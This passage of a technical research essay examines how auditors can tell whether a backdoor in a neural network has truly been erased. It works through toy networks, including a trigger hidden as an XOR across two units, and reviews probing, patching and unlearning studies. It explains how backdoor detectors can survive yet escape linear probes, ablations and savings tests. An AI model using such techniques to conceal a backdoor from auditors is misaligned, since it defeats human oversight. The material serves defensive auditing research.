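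With the readout cut, $h$ is still 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, so a probe on $h$ is always right about the trigger. But changing $h$ cannot affect the label.

With the detector cut, $h$ is 0 on every input. The trigger cannot be decoded from $h$ and has no effect on the output, so this network passes both the decodability and causal tests.

A probe that measures $h$ without noise can also read the trigger perfectly on the reference network, where the hidden unit is 0.1 with the trigger and 0 without it. The readout-cut network therefore has no excess decodability over the reference, even though its detector is ten times as strong. If the probe's measurements had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, however, a threshold halfway between each network's two values would be right 97.7% of the time on the readout-cut network and 57.9% of the time on the reference.

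### Retraining on one example

For the relearning test, take one favourable review with the trigger and train each network to label it negative. The loss is $\log(1+e^{z})$, the usual cross-entropy loss for a negative target. Its slope with respect to $z$ is $s=1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a gradient step of size 1 changes the weights to

$$u \leftarrow u + s\,b, \qquad b \leftarrow b + s\,u$$

with both updates using the old values. All three networks start with $z$ at or near 1, where $s$ is about 0.73. The table gives $ub$ after each step, up to the step at which the payload returns.

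| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout cut | 0 | 0.731 | **1.836** | | | |
| Detector cut | 0 | **6.580** | | | | |
| Reference | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.089 | 0.261 | 0.734 | **1.801** |

The readout-cut network needs two training steps to learn the payload, the detector-cut network needs one, and the reference needs five. Savings are the share of the reference's training that a purified network can skip, so they are $1-2/5$, or 60%, for the readout cut and $1-1/5$, or 80%, for the detector cut. The detector-cut network, which passed both of the other tests, relearns the payload fastest.

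Whole steps are a coarse unit when the counts are this small. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models that relearn a language, measured accuracy every 100 steps and interpolated linearly between the two nearest measurements to estimate when a model reached the threshold. The same calculation here gives crossing points of 1.24, 0.15 and 4.25 steps, which raises savings to 71% and 96%.

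The detector-cut network relearns the payload so quickly because its readout weight, $b=3$, is nonzero. This weight always multiplies zero, so a network with $u=0$ and $b=0$ would have the same activations and outputs on every input, and no probe or ablation on the network's own activations could distinguish the two. But the second network would never learn the payload from this training, because each weight's update is proportional to the other weight and both are zero.

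Activation patching between networks finds both leftover parts if the defender has kept the original backdoored network. Copying $h=1$ from the original into the detector-cut network gives $z=1-3=-2$, and the payload returns. The same copy into the reference gives $z=0.9$, which does not restore the payload. In the other direction, copying $h=1$ from the readout-cut network into the original restores the payload, while copying $h=0.1$ from the reference gives $z=0.7$ and does not.

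### What savings depend on

The result depends only on the sizes of the weights, so it does not show that a leftover readout is generally more dangerous than a leftover detector. The updates are symmetric in $u$ and $b$. If the backdoored network had started with $u=3$ and $b=1$, the readout-cut network would need one step and the detector-cut network two.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, worked out the mathematics for a similar network with one hidden unit, trained on squared error in infinitely small steps. They show that, when both layers have the same learning rate, the difference between the squared weights stays constant during training. Their result carries over to the loss used here, because $u$ and $b$ affect the logit only through their product. With $P=ub$ and $\delta=b^2-u^2$, the product grows at the rate

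$$\frac{dP}{d\tau} = s\,(u^2+b^2) = s\sqrt{\delta^2+4P^2}$$

where $\tau$ is training time. At the start, the square root is 9 for the detector-cut network, 1 for the readout-cut network and 0.02 for the reference, which matches the order in which they relearn. Full steps of size 1 don't keep $\delta$ constant, but they leave the order unchanged.

In a backdoor with $u=0.2$ and $b=15$, the product is also 3, so it gives the same logit as the original backdoor on every input. Cutting its readout leaves $u=0.2$ and $b=0$, and retraining then takes five steps, as many as the reference. The same cut therefore gives savings of 60% on the original network and zero on this one, although the two behaved identically before it. An auditor who saw zero savings would call the second backdoor erased, although its detector is intact and twice as strong as the reference's.

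The choice of reference has an equally large effect. A clean network with $u=b=0.5$ also labels every review correctly, with or without the trigger, but it learns the payload in two steps. With this network as the reference, savings fall from 60% to zero for the readout cut and from 80% to 50% for the detector cut.

Savings can also be negative while the detector is intact. Suppose a defender has trained the network to resist the trigger, and it ends up with $u=1$ and $b=-0.9$, so the trigger now makes a favourable label more likely. Retraining first has to reverse the sign of $b$, and the payload returns only after six steps, for savings of −20%. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in networks that had learned an artificial grammar and then been fine-tuned to stop using some of its rules. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning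 the deleted rules took longer than learning them from random weights, because training first had to undo the suppression.

### A trigger hidden in two units

A fourth network has a working backdoor that a linear probe can't find. It replaces $h$ with two hidden units, $p$ and $q$. On each input, $r$ is a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, chosen independently of the trigger. Then

$$p=r,\qquad q=r(2t-1),\qquad z=c-3\,\frac{|p+q|}{2}$$

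With the trigger, $p$ and $q$ have the same sign and $|p+q|/2$ is 1. Without it, they have opposite signs and cancel to 0. The logit is therefore the same as in the original backdoored network on every input, and ASR is 100%.

| | $r=+1$ | $r=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger present, $(p,q)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(-1,-1)$ |
| Trigger absent, $(p,q)$ | $(1,-1)$ | $(-1,1)$ |

Each unit on its own takes its two values with equal probability in both rows, so it carries no information about the trigger. The mean of $(p,q)$ is $(0,0)$ in both rows, so the pair satisfies linear guardedness. A linear probe trained with any convex loss does no better than a constant guess.

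A threshold chosen by hand can still do better, though, because linear guardedness doesn't rule it out. If half the inputs have the trigger, the rule "triggered if $p+q$ is above 1" is right in three of the four cases, or 75% of the time. No straight line classifies all four correctly. A probe with two nonlinear units can read the trigger perfectly by computing $|p+q|$, as the network does.

The trigger is also hidden from a linear probe at only one layer. If $|p+q|/2$ is a unit in the next layer, a linear probe there decodes the trigger without error, so an auditor who probes every layer would find it.

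The trigger here is present when two signs match, which makes it the negation of their exclusive-or (XOR). Such a code would be harder to hide in large language models than in this network if larger models tend to make XORs linearly readable. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses experiments in which linear probes on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 could read XORs of features that seemed to have no use in combination. Other participants in the discussion had less success. One pointed out that a probe can reach about 75% accuracy by computing "or" instead, and that probes on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model beat that figure only in the last layer, at one point in training. Another, using a different model and reporting low confidence, got over 90% on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR.

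### Ablating one of the two units

Suppose an auditor tests whether the backdoor uses $q$ by replacing $q$ with its mean, which is 0. Then $|p+q|/2$ is ½ on every input, and a favourable review always gets $z=1-1.5=-0.5$. ASR stays at 100%, so an auditor who looked only at ASR would conclude that the backdoor doesn't use $q$.

But the network now labels every clean favourable review as negative too, so the false triggering rate has risen from 0% to 100%. The ablation has removed the network's dependence on the trigger and left the payload permanently active.

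This outcome also depends on the size of the readout. If the readout were 1.5 instead of 3, the backdoor would still work, with $z=-0.5$ on triggered favourable reviews. Setting $q$ to 0 would then give $z=0.25$ on every favourable review, so ASR would fall to 0%, clean labels would stay correct, and the same ablation would support the opposite conclusion.

However, $q$ is never 0 in normal use. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, which tests explanations of a model by swapping activations between inputs, argues against zero and mean ablation partly for this reason. It recommends resampling, which replaces an activation with its value on another random input. In its toy example, a backup module takes over only when the main module's output is zero. Zeroing that output makes the main module look irrelevant, while resampling it lowers performance and shows that the model relies on the main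 module.

In the two-unit network, resampling gives $q$ a random sign unrelated to $p$. The two match half the time, so ASR falls from 100% to 50% and the false triggering rate rises from 0% to 50%. Both changes reveal the dependence on $q$. The rates are the same whether or not the input supplying $q$ had the trigger, because $q$ alone carries no information about it. Copying both units together from a triggered input always produces the payload.

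Resampling can also miss the dependence if the auditor averages over the wrong inputs. In a test set of favourable reviews, half of them with the trigger, resampling $q$ raises the average logit on the triggered half from −2 to −0.5 and lowers it on the clean half from 1 to −0.5. The overall average is −0.5 before and after, and the network still labels half of the reviews negative. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* warns that resampling can fail to reject a false explanation because effects cancel in this way. Measuring triggered and clean inputs separately avoids the cancellation here.

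### The verdicts

The table shows whether the backdoor counts as erased under each criterion. For decodability, the probe is linear, noiseless and trained on the hidden units ($h$, or $p$ and $q$).

| Network | ASR | Decodability | Causal use | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100% | Not erased: perfect probe | Not erased: trigger lowers $z$ by 3 | Not erased: payload already present |
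| Readout cut | 0% | Depends on the standard: perfect probe, as on the reference | Erased: no effect | Not erased: 2 steps, savings 60% |
| Detector cut | 0% | Erased: no better than a constant | Erased: no effect | Not erased: 1 step, savings 80% |
| Two-unit code | 100% | Erased: no better than a constant | Not erased: trigger lowers $z$ by 3 | Not erased: payload already present |
| Reference | 0% | Baseline: perfect probe | Baseline: trigger lowers $z$ by 0.01 | Baseline: 5 steps |

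The two-unit backdoor has an ASR of 100%, so nobody who knew the trigger would call it erased. Its test result matters for parts of a model that an auditor checks only with a linear probe. The detector-cut network is more worrying for an audit because it passes every test except retraining and patching from the original.

### From two weights to billions

The arithmetic proves that these disagreements are possible, but not how often they occur in large models. Several features of the toy network make it a poor basis for estimating that frequency.

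Clean fine-tuning leaves the toy network's backdoor unchanged, because $t$ is 0 on a clean input and so $u$ and $b$ receive no gradient. This is the case in which clean and poisoned gradients are at right angles. The two cuts therefore had to be made by hand, and the toy network gives no evidence on whether fine-tuning a language model would damage the readout, the detector, both or neither.

For the same reason, a purified toy network can't regain its payload through training on clean data. Larger networks can recover knowledge that way. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, 2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, such as four particular inputs all being true, and then made them unlearn one clause. The networks had no backdoors, and their weights were simple enough to read directly. When the clause had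 been unlearned by gradient ascent, training only on the other clauses restored it within 60 epochs in 46% of runs. When it had been unlearned by subtracting a "task vector", the weight change produced by extra training on the clause, the figure was 83%. The weights moved almost straight back towards their original values.

Kodama and colleagues' results agree with the toy on one point. Their third method trained a student network on data without the target clause, so the student is the closest thing to a reference model. When they retrained the networks on the clause, the student took a median of 17 epochs to relearn it, compared with 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after task-vector subtraction, which are savings of about 59% and 41% relative to the student. They leave open whether their findings apply to larger models.

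The toy also has only one path from trigger to payload, so cutting it anywhere stops the trigger from producing the payload. For the French backdoor in Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues found that the ten most important early heads together accounted for only about 20–25% of the effect. Models can also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* reports that when one layer of attention heads in a language model was ablated, a later layer appeared to take over its function. An ablation could therefore leave the payload in place even though the model had been using the ablated part. The toy has no spare layer, so it can't reproduce this.

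Finally, $h$ has no purpose apart from the backdoor, so the defender can delete $h$ without affecting the network's other behavior. In the Gaperon models, the trigger shares some heads with ordinary language, so there may be no edit that removes the backdoor as cleanly as setting $u$ or $b$ to zero does here.

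## Information that is readable but unused, or used but hard to read

In the toy network with its readout cut, a probe on the hidden unit could still detect the trigger perfectly, although the trigger had no effect on the label. Trained models can also keep such a readable trace. It counts as part of a surviving backdoor under the decodability criterion, but only as a remnant of the backdoor's training under the causal-use criterion.

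### A trigger that the model has to compute

The experiment closest to this question used the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each prompt gave some invented facts about the user, such as gender, education, age and employment, and then asked for a short explanation of a topic. The trigger was a decision tree over these facts. For example, a tree might branch first on whether the user is male and then, depending on the result, on either their employment or their type of account. When the tree's output was yes, the model had to use "surprise" or a variant of the word in its explanation.

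The experimenter chose a computed trigger because any model can represent a phrase in its prompt, so finding that phrase with a probe proves little. To detect the trigger in these prompts, the model had to combine several facts, and it had no reason to combine them in that particular way before the backdoor training. Very high probe accuracy would therefore suggest that the model was evaluating the tree.

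At each of the experiment's three stages, the experimenter trained linear probes on 1,000 prompts to predict the tree's answer from the residual stream at the start of the model's reply, and tested them on 500 more.

1. Before any training, the best probe at any layer was 74% accurate. Some accuracy was to be expected, because facts such as gender correlate with the tree's answer and the model already represented them. A probe for gender alone was 100% accurate at several layers.
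2. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples then installed the backdoor. The model produced the payload on 1,967 of 1,968 triggered prompts and on 56 of 2,128 clean ones. Probe accuracy reached 100% at layer 13.
3. Finally, the model learned to give normal explanations to every user, whatever the tree's answer. The payload almost disappeared, but a probe at layer 16 was still about 90% accurate. After longer training, on 10,000 examples, accuracy was about 85%.

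The last stage paired the trigger with normal answers, so it was not clean fine-tuning. It resembles what Min and colleagues call exact purification, which made their image classifiers resist retraining. Even this more direct training left a readable trace in Llama.

With 500 test prompts, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain the difference from 74%. If accuracy had stayed at 100%, that would have been strong evidence that the model still computed the tree's answer and ignored it. But 90% was hard to interpret, and probes for individual facts and branches of the tree gave messy results. The experimenter concluded that the second round of training had not simply undone the first, but otherwise found the experiment rather uninformative.

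A linear probe can do well even if the model doesn't compute the tree's answer. For example, a smaller tree might switch the payload on for men who are employed and for women who have a premium account. A probe could give 3 points for a premium account, 1 for employment and 1 for being male, and predict "trigger" when the total is above 1.5. If all eight combinations of these facts are equally likely, the probe is right for seven of them, or 87.5% of the time, just by adding up separate facts. Training could therefore have destroyed Llama's computation of the tree but left the facts in a form that a probe could add up.

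The untrained model's 74% doesn't rule this out, because the backdoor training may have made the facts easier to read at the position the experimenter probed. The corresponding figure for the real tree would be different, because that tree had more facts than the small one. An auditor could find it by fitting a linear rule to the facts, without using the model.

A score of 90% could also be an average over very different prompts. If the model still computed the answer perfectly for 60% of users and the probe was 75% accurate on the rest, the overall score would be 90%, and a large part of the detector would have survived intact.

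The experimenter later thought that meaningless facts, such as random ID numbers, would have given a cleaner baseline, since Llama presumably does some computation with a user's age and gender anyway. It would also help to replace the untrained Llama, which had not been trained on these prompts, with a copy that had gone through only the last stage. Comparing against that copy would show how much of the score came from the last stage of training.

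### Memorised text and its controls

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) studied text that language models had memorised, not backdoors. They asked whether activations contain a general sign that a passage is memorised, and whether the model needs that sign to recite the passage.

Their main tests used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They took seven passages that the model had memorised, including the opening of a common software licence, and paraphrased each in the same style. The model couldn't recite the paraphrases. They then trained a linear probe to separate six of the passages from their paraphrases and tested it on the seventh pair, repeating this with each pair held out in turn. This prevented the probe from succeeding by memorising the words of the passage it was tested on.

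An original and its paraphrase might still differ in ways unrelated to memory. To measure this, they trained the same kind of probe to separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised, and subtracted its accuracy:

$$g=\mathrm{acc}(\text{memorised},\text{paraphrase})-\mathrm{acc}(\text{paraphrase},\text{second paraphrase})$$

This gap peaked at 0.643 after the fourth of the model's six layers. They then projected the probe's direction out of the residual stream at that layer, as one round of INLP would. The gap there fell to 0.161, but the model continued to recite the passages. Depending on the passage, the log-probability of the memorised text fell by between 0.053 and 0.116 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural, and a loss of 0.116 makes a token about 11% less likely.)

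Reciting the text therefore depends little on this direction at this layer. The model may still use the information, because some of the signal remained and later layers partly rebuilt it, as they did in BERT after an early removal. The memorised passages also lost two to five times as much log-probability as other text, which lost 0.025 nats, so the direction may have had a small role in recall. Removing other directions of similar importance would show whether this difference is unusual.

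The gap also needs a baseline. A randomly initialised Pythia-70M, which had memorised nothing, had an average gap of 0.188 across its layers, compared with 0.323 for the trained model. More than half of the trained model's average gap could come from the passages and the architecture. After Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction, the trained model's average fell to 0.193, almost the same as the random network's.

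The averages don't show how the gap changed across layers. In the random network, it was largest after the first layer, at 0.327, and fell to −0.042 by the last. In the trained model, it was still 0.241 after the last layer, so a signal in the later layers is better evidence of memorisation. A larger test, with 30 passages known to be in the model's training data, also supports the signal. The probe's accuracy reached 0.965 on held-out passages, compared with an average of 0.556 when the labels were random. But in a separate control that matched the vocabulary of memorised and unmemorised text, accuracy was only between 0.59 and 0.73.

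### Scores after unlearning

Rupa and Andy next tested whether published unlearning methods remove the signal. Negative preference optimisation, like gradient ascent, makes the memorised text less likely. Refusal tuning trains the model to decline, and representation misdirection changes its internal activations. Their own method, probe-geometry alignment, trains the model to make memorised passages and paraphrases look alike along the direction a probe reads. In the table, higher perplexity means the model predicts ordinary text less well.

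| Method | Fall in recall (nats per token) | Perplexity on other text | Probe score, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 191.1 | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 10,198.5 | 0.929 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 18.99 | 491.1 | 0.929 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.02 | 285.3 | 0.857 |
| Refusal tuning | 1.05 | 240.6 | 0.929 |
| Probe-geometry alignment | 3.25 | 215.5 | 1.000 |

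The output changed a lot in some rows while the probe score hardly moved. To tell whether the memorisation signal survived, we need to compare that score with what a probe would get without any signal.

Each score in the table is the larger of $a$ and $1-a$, where $a$ is the probe's accuracy, because a probe that is always wrong becomes always right when its answers are reversed. With this correction, a probe that guesses by coin flip on each of the seven passages has an average score of 0.656 instead of 0.5.

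When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels 200 times, 5% of the resulting scores were at or above about 0.929, the original model's score. They took the best score from layers two to six each time, so this null is too strict for a score from the last layer alone. Even so, the test is too small to support much. With seven passages and seven paraphrases, 0.929 means 13 correct answers out of 14 and 0.857 means 12. The one-answer difference in the table can't show whether unlearning left the signal untouched or weakened it.

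They also report perfect scores after unlearning in a much smaller transformer trained to recall one secret sentence. These scores are even less informative, because with only one memorised sentence, a probe can always learn to recognise it. In a repeat of this test with eight different secrets, they describe the probe as saturated by construction.

A test with nine memorised strings and a reference model gives better evidence. The reference model was a second small network that had never memorised the strings, and the original network was trained to imitate its predictions. This reduced the probability of reciting the memorised text from 0.98 to about 0.00003. But the probe could still detect something that the output no longer revealed. Its best score was 0.922 in the imitating network, compared with 0.661, which is close to guessing, in the reference model. Part of this difference may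 be due to starting from the original network's weights, a problem that also affects the backdoor existence coefficient.

These findings may not carry over to planted behaviour. When Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M to memorise a new secret, a probe trained on naturally memorised text scored it at 0.500 at almost every layer. Probes also found no signal common to five planted secrets. A backdoor is also planted, so an auditor can't assume that a probe for ordinary memorisation would detect it.

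### How accuracy can fall below chance

The probe that produced the score of 1.000 for probe-geometry alignment was wrong every time before correction, and an auditor might mistake its 0% accuracy for complete erasure.

Suppose memorised passages are at +1 along some direction and paraphrases are at −1. A probe that classifies everything above 0 as memorised is always right. If an edit moves the memorised passages to −1 and the paraphrases to +1, the same probe is always wrong, although the two groups are as far apart as before. The edit has reversed the signal without removing any of it, so anyone who notices can correct the probe by reversing its answers. Rupa and Andy interpret their 0% result this way.

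There is another possible explanation, because they trained a new probe after the edit and a new probe should normally learn the new orientation. Let $D_i$ be the activation for memorised passage $i$ minus the activation for its paraphrase. A simple probe trained on every pair except $i$ points along the sum of the other differences. If the edit has made the average difference zero, then

$$w=\sum_{j\ne i}D_j=-D_i,\qquad w^{\top}D_i=-\lVert D_i\rVert^2<0$$

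and the probe ranks every held-out pair in the wrong order. For example, let the differences along one direction be 2, −1 and −1. Leaving out the 2 makes the probe point towards negative values, while leaving out either −1 makes it point towards positive ones. It is wrong all three times, although no single orientation is right for all three pairs.

Equal average activations are also the condition for linear guardedness, so leave-one-out accuracy can be 0% when the edit has erased the linear signal from the tested passages. This may not be what happened in Rupa and Andy's experiment, because they used logistic regression and their training only pushes the averages closer together. If the probe were tested on memorised passages that the edit never used, an accuracy near 0% would support a reversed signal, while 50% would suggest an effect of the leave-one-out test.

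### Influential activations that a probe reads poorly

The opposite mismatch appeared in an image model without a backdoor. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts black squares and rectangles on a grid. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and passes a vector for each patch through its layers, along with a summary vector (the CLS token) from which it computes its answer. Their 12-layer model counted up to ten objects with 100% accuracy.

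One experiment used an image with two objects and a copy with one of them removed. The researchers copied activations from one image's run into the other's, layer by layer, and checked whether the predicted count changed. They also trained linear probes to predict the number of objects from a single activation.

| Activation | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Changes the count; weakly readable | No effect; over 90% readable |
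| Summary vector | No effect; about 90% readable | Changes the count; readable |

The most surprising result came from object patches in the middle layers. Both images contained the first object in the same place, but copying its activation from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. The activation must have carried some information about the rest of the image, even though a probe couldn't reliably read the total from it. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

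Attention in the middle layers still seems to be moving information from the objects to the summary vector. The summary vector already contains a fairly accurate count, but later layers continue to update it, so replacing it at that stage does not change the answer. By the final layers, the answer depends on the summary vector, and the object patches hold copies of the count that the model does not use.

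This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the two tests measured different things. The probe was scored on the exact count, from one to ten, while the patching test in the main example measured only whether an activation could change the answer from one to two. In images with more objects, patching often changed the count without restoring the correct total. An activation that carries only the signal "there is another object" could therefore change the answer when patched, even if a probe couldn't read the exact count from it. The probes also had to fit 768 dimensions with only about 750 training images, which may have lowered their scores.

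The equivalent mistake in a backdoored language model is to probe for the wrong property. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English at each layer of Gaperon-8B. On prompts with the Latin trigger, the probes gave French a low probability throughout layers 17 to 26, then one near 1 at the last layer. Yet the switch to French depended on the signal at the final position in each of those layers.

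These probes were built to detect the payload's language, not the trigger. A probe trained on prompts with and without the trigger might have detected it easily, since the autoencoder features that Antoun and colleagues found at layer 15 of the same model responded to it. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the trigger's signal is orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English. But they also found that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so it may not be stable enough there for that explanation to hold. Their result suggests that a probe chosen by the payload can miss the trigger's signal, but it doesn't show that the backdoor is hard for every linear probe to read.

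Intervening on readable information can also be inconclusive. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that both interpret and generate images, and removed directions from their activations during text-only tasks. In the BAGEL model, removing a direction associated with image generation lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on symbolic ones. A probe could also read spatial information in the pathway for interpreting images, but no direction or group of directions they tested there had such a selective effect. Removing them damaged performance more broadly. This doesn't show that the information is unused, because it may be mixed up with other things the model needs.

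### Features that a probe reads and features that drive the output

Even when a probe finds a direction that the model uses, the largest parts of the probe may not be the parts that matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model without a planted backdoor. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False".

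They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activation at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked the features first by the alignment between the probe's weight vector $w$ and each feature's direction $d_i$, and then by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each feature's strength $f_i$. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although two random lists of 100 would share fewer than one on average.

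They tested what the features did by removing them and counting how often the model's answer changed. They also measured the relative change in the probe's score. Every row in the table except the first is for a set of 16 features.

| What they removed | Answers that changed | Change in probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | not given |
| Features selected by alignment and strength | 17.6% | 0.399 |
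| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its score more than three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed about half as many answers. This is partly because alignment ignores how strongly a feature is active. A feature contributes its strength times its alignment, $f_i\,w^{\top}d_i$, to the probe's score, so one with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 contributes 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues took strength into account, 16 features had almost as much effect on the answers as the probe's whole direction.

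The title makes the result sound more negative than it is. The truth probe had found a direction that the model uses, and even the features chosen by alignment alone changed many more answers than random ones. The attempt to judge a feature's importance from the probe's weights is what failed. The abstract contrasts a rate of up to 27% for shared features with 6% for features that only the probe ranks highly, but the 27% comes from a set of 54 features. When the features were chosen on half of the data and tested on the other half, the rates were 12.2% and 8.5%. This much smaller difference comes mainly from one model and one layer.

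Removing more of the shared features raised the share of changed answers to 31% at 96 features, but removing all 126 unexpectedly lowered it to 10%. The last features pushed the answer the other way, so removing them partly cancelled the effect of removing the others. Ablating every feature that responds to a trigger could hide strong effects in the same way.

### Properties that a model has no need for

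A trace can also be readable because training did nothing to remove it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models were older sentence encoders, not transformers, and had no backdoors. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose the right answer.

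A probe could still read tense from these models. In one type of encoder, probe accuracy was 82.79% after past-tense training and 82.93% after training on the same amount of ordinary data, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. In a separate comparison on the full training set, probe accuracy for the same type of encoder was 82.48% with pretrained vectors and 61.40% with random ones. Properties that a probe finds in a purified model may likewise come from its earlier training, so the reference model should have the same starting point.

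Unused information also came from sources other than pretrained vectors. Ravichander and colleagues trained models to check whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. The presence of *c* was useless for the task, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. The probe's accuracy fell when they made the model's representation smaller, which suggests that large models keep irrelevant details partly because they have room for them.

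This is good evidence that a readable property may have no function, but that is a less natural explanation for the trace in Llama. Whether a string contains a *c* is a simple property of the input, whereas the answer to a decision tree depends on a combination of facts that the model didn't need to compute before the backdoor training. If the probe was reading that answer, the model learned to represent it during the backdoor training, but this doesn't show whether the representation can affect the model's behavior now.

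### An inert by-product or a dormant detector

On one reading, the trace is an inert by-product. Once the payload stops appearing, further training on normal answers has little left to correct, so it need not remove every earlier step of the computation. The early layers may still compute part of the tree's answer even though nothing uses it. If so, counting the trace as a surviving backdoor would make purification harder without making the model safer.

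On the other reading, the trace comes from a dormant detector that still responds to the trigger but is no longer connected to the payload. Huang and colleagues saw old triggers set off new payloads in language-model agents, so a detector that has no effect now may gain one after more training. The experimenter who built the decision-tree backdoor also saw a model keep computing an answer that it withheld. When the prompt asked for the median of a list of numbers and said that the answer would help with a harmful plan, the model refused, but a probe could read the correct median about as accurately as when the model answered.

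The probe score alone can't separate these readings, because both predict that the trace is readable. An experiment would have to isolate the tree's answer from the facts that go into it and then test what the answer can do. In the smaller tree, employment changes the answer for men but not for women. With $\bar h$ as the average activation for each group, and the type of account equally common in all four, an auditor could compute

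$$\Delta=\big[\bar h(\text{man, employed})-\bar h(\text{man, unemployed})\big]-\big[\bar h(\text{woman, employed})-\bar h(\text{woman, unemployed})\big]$$

If the activations are just the sum of a separate contribution from each fact, the contributions cancel and $\Delta$ is zero. If they also contain a vector $v$ whenever the tree's answer is yes, $\Delta$ equals $v$. A model might combine gender and employment for ordinary reasons, so the auditor should subtract the $\Delta$ of a reference model that received the final training but never had the backdoor. Using meaningless facts would make this correction smaller.

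The auditor could then add the remaining vector to the original backdoored model's activations on clean prompts, at the layer where the vector was measured. This is a narrower version of copying activations from the purified model into the original. If the word "surprise" appeared much more often than after adding a random vector of the same length, the original model's payload generator could still use the signal, which would support the dormant-detector reading. Adding a larger multiple of the vector to the purified model would test whether its own payload generator still works but receives too weak a signal.

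If neither test found an effect, the by-product reading would become more plausible, but the signal might have changed into a form that the old generator can't use and a new one could learn to use. To check, the auditor could erase the trace from one of two copies of the purified model and compare how quickly they relearn the payload. The erasure would have to stay in place at every later layer during retraining, since results from Pythia-70M suggest that a model can rebuild a signal removed at only one layer.

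## Can an intervention show that a backdoor is no longer used?

If an auditor edits a purified model to erase the leftover trace of a trigger and the payload's score doesn't change, the model may no longer use the trace. But the score might also stay the same because the edit left much of the trace in place, because it damaged something else and that damage offset the effect of removing the trace, or because the model uses the trace only on prompts the auditor didn't try.

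### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how much of a property remains after an edit and how much else the edit changes. They edited the activations of BERT, which has no backdoor, and ran validation probes on the edited activations. These probes are classifiers trained separately, on other data, to predict each property from unedited activations.

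Completeness is how fully the edit changed the property it targeted. A removal aims to leave the activation with no value for the property, so the validation probe should give every value the same probability. A counterfactual edit replaces one value with another, such as singular with plural, so the probe should be certain of the new value. Let $\hat P$ be the probe's probabilities after the edit, $P^*$ the ideal ones, $k$ the number of possible values, and $\delta$ the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Then

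$$c_{\text{counterfactual}}=1-\delta(\hat P,P^*),\qquad c_{\text{removal}}=1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P,P^*)$$

Selectivity is how little the edit changed a property that it should have left alone:

$$s=1-\frac{\delta(\hat P_{\text{other}},P_{\text{other}})}{m}$$

where $m$ is the furthest the probe's probabilities could have moved. If a probe gave "plural" a probability of 90% before the edit and 60% after it, the distance is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, and selectivity is 0.67. (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for the gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.) Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into reliability, their harmonic mean. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its low completeness keeps its reliability low.

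Their test sentences had a blank for the verb, as in "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and used the number of the nearer noun, "keys", to measure selectivity. The table gives final-layer scores at each method's most reliable setting.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
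| FGSM | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger settings generally made an edit more complete but less selective, and no method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear edits, which follow the gradient of a neural-network probe, did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three layers. More reliable edits tended to have a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb, so an unreliable edit could easily make a property look unused.

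AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the difference in their completeness comes from the type of edit. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal creates activations unlike any the validation probes have seen, because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural.

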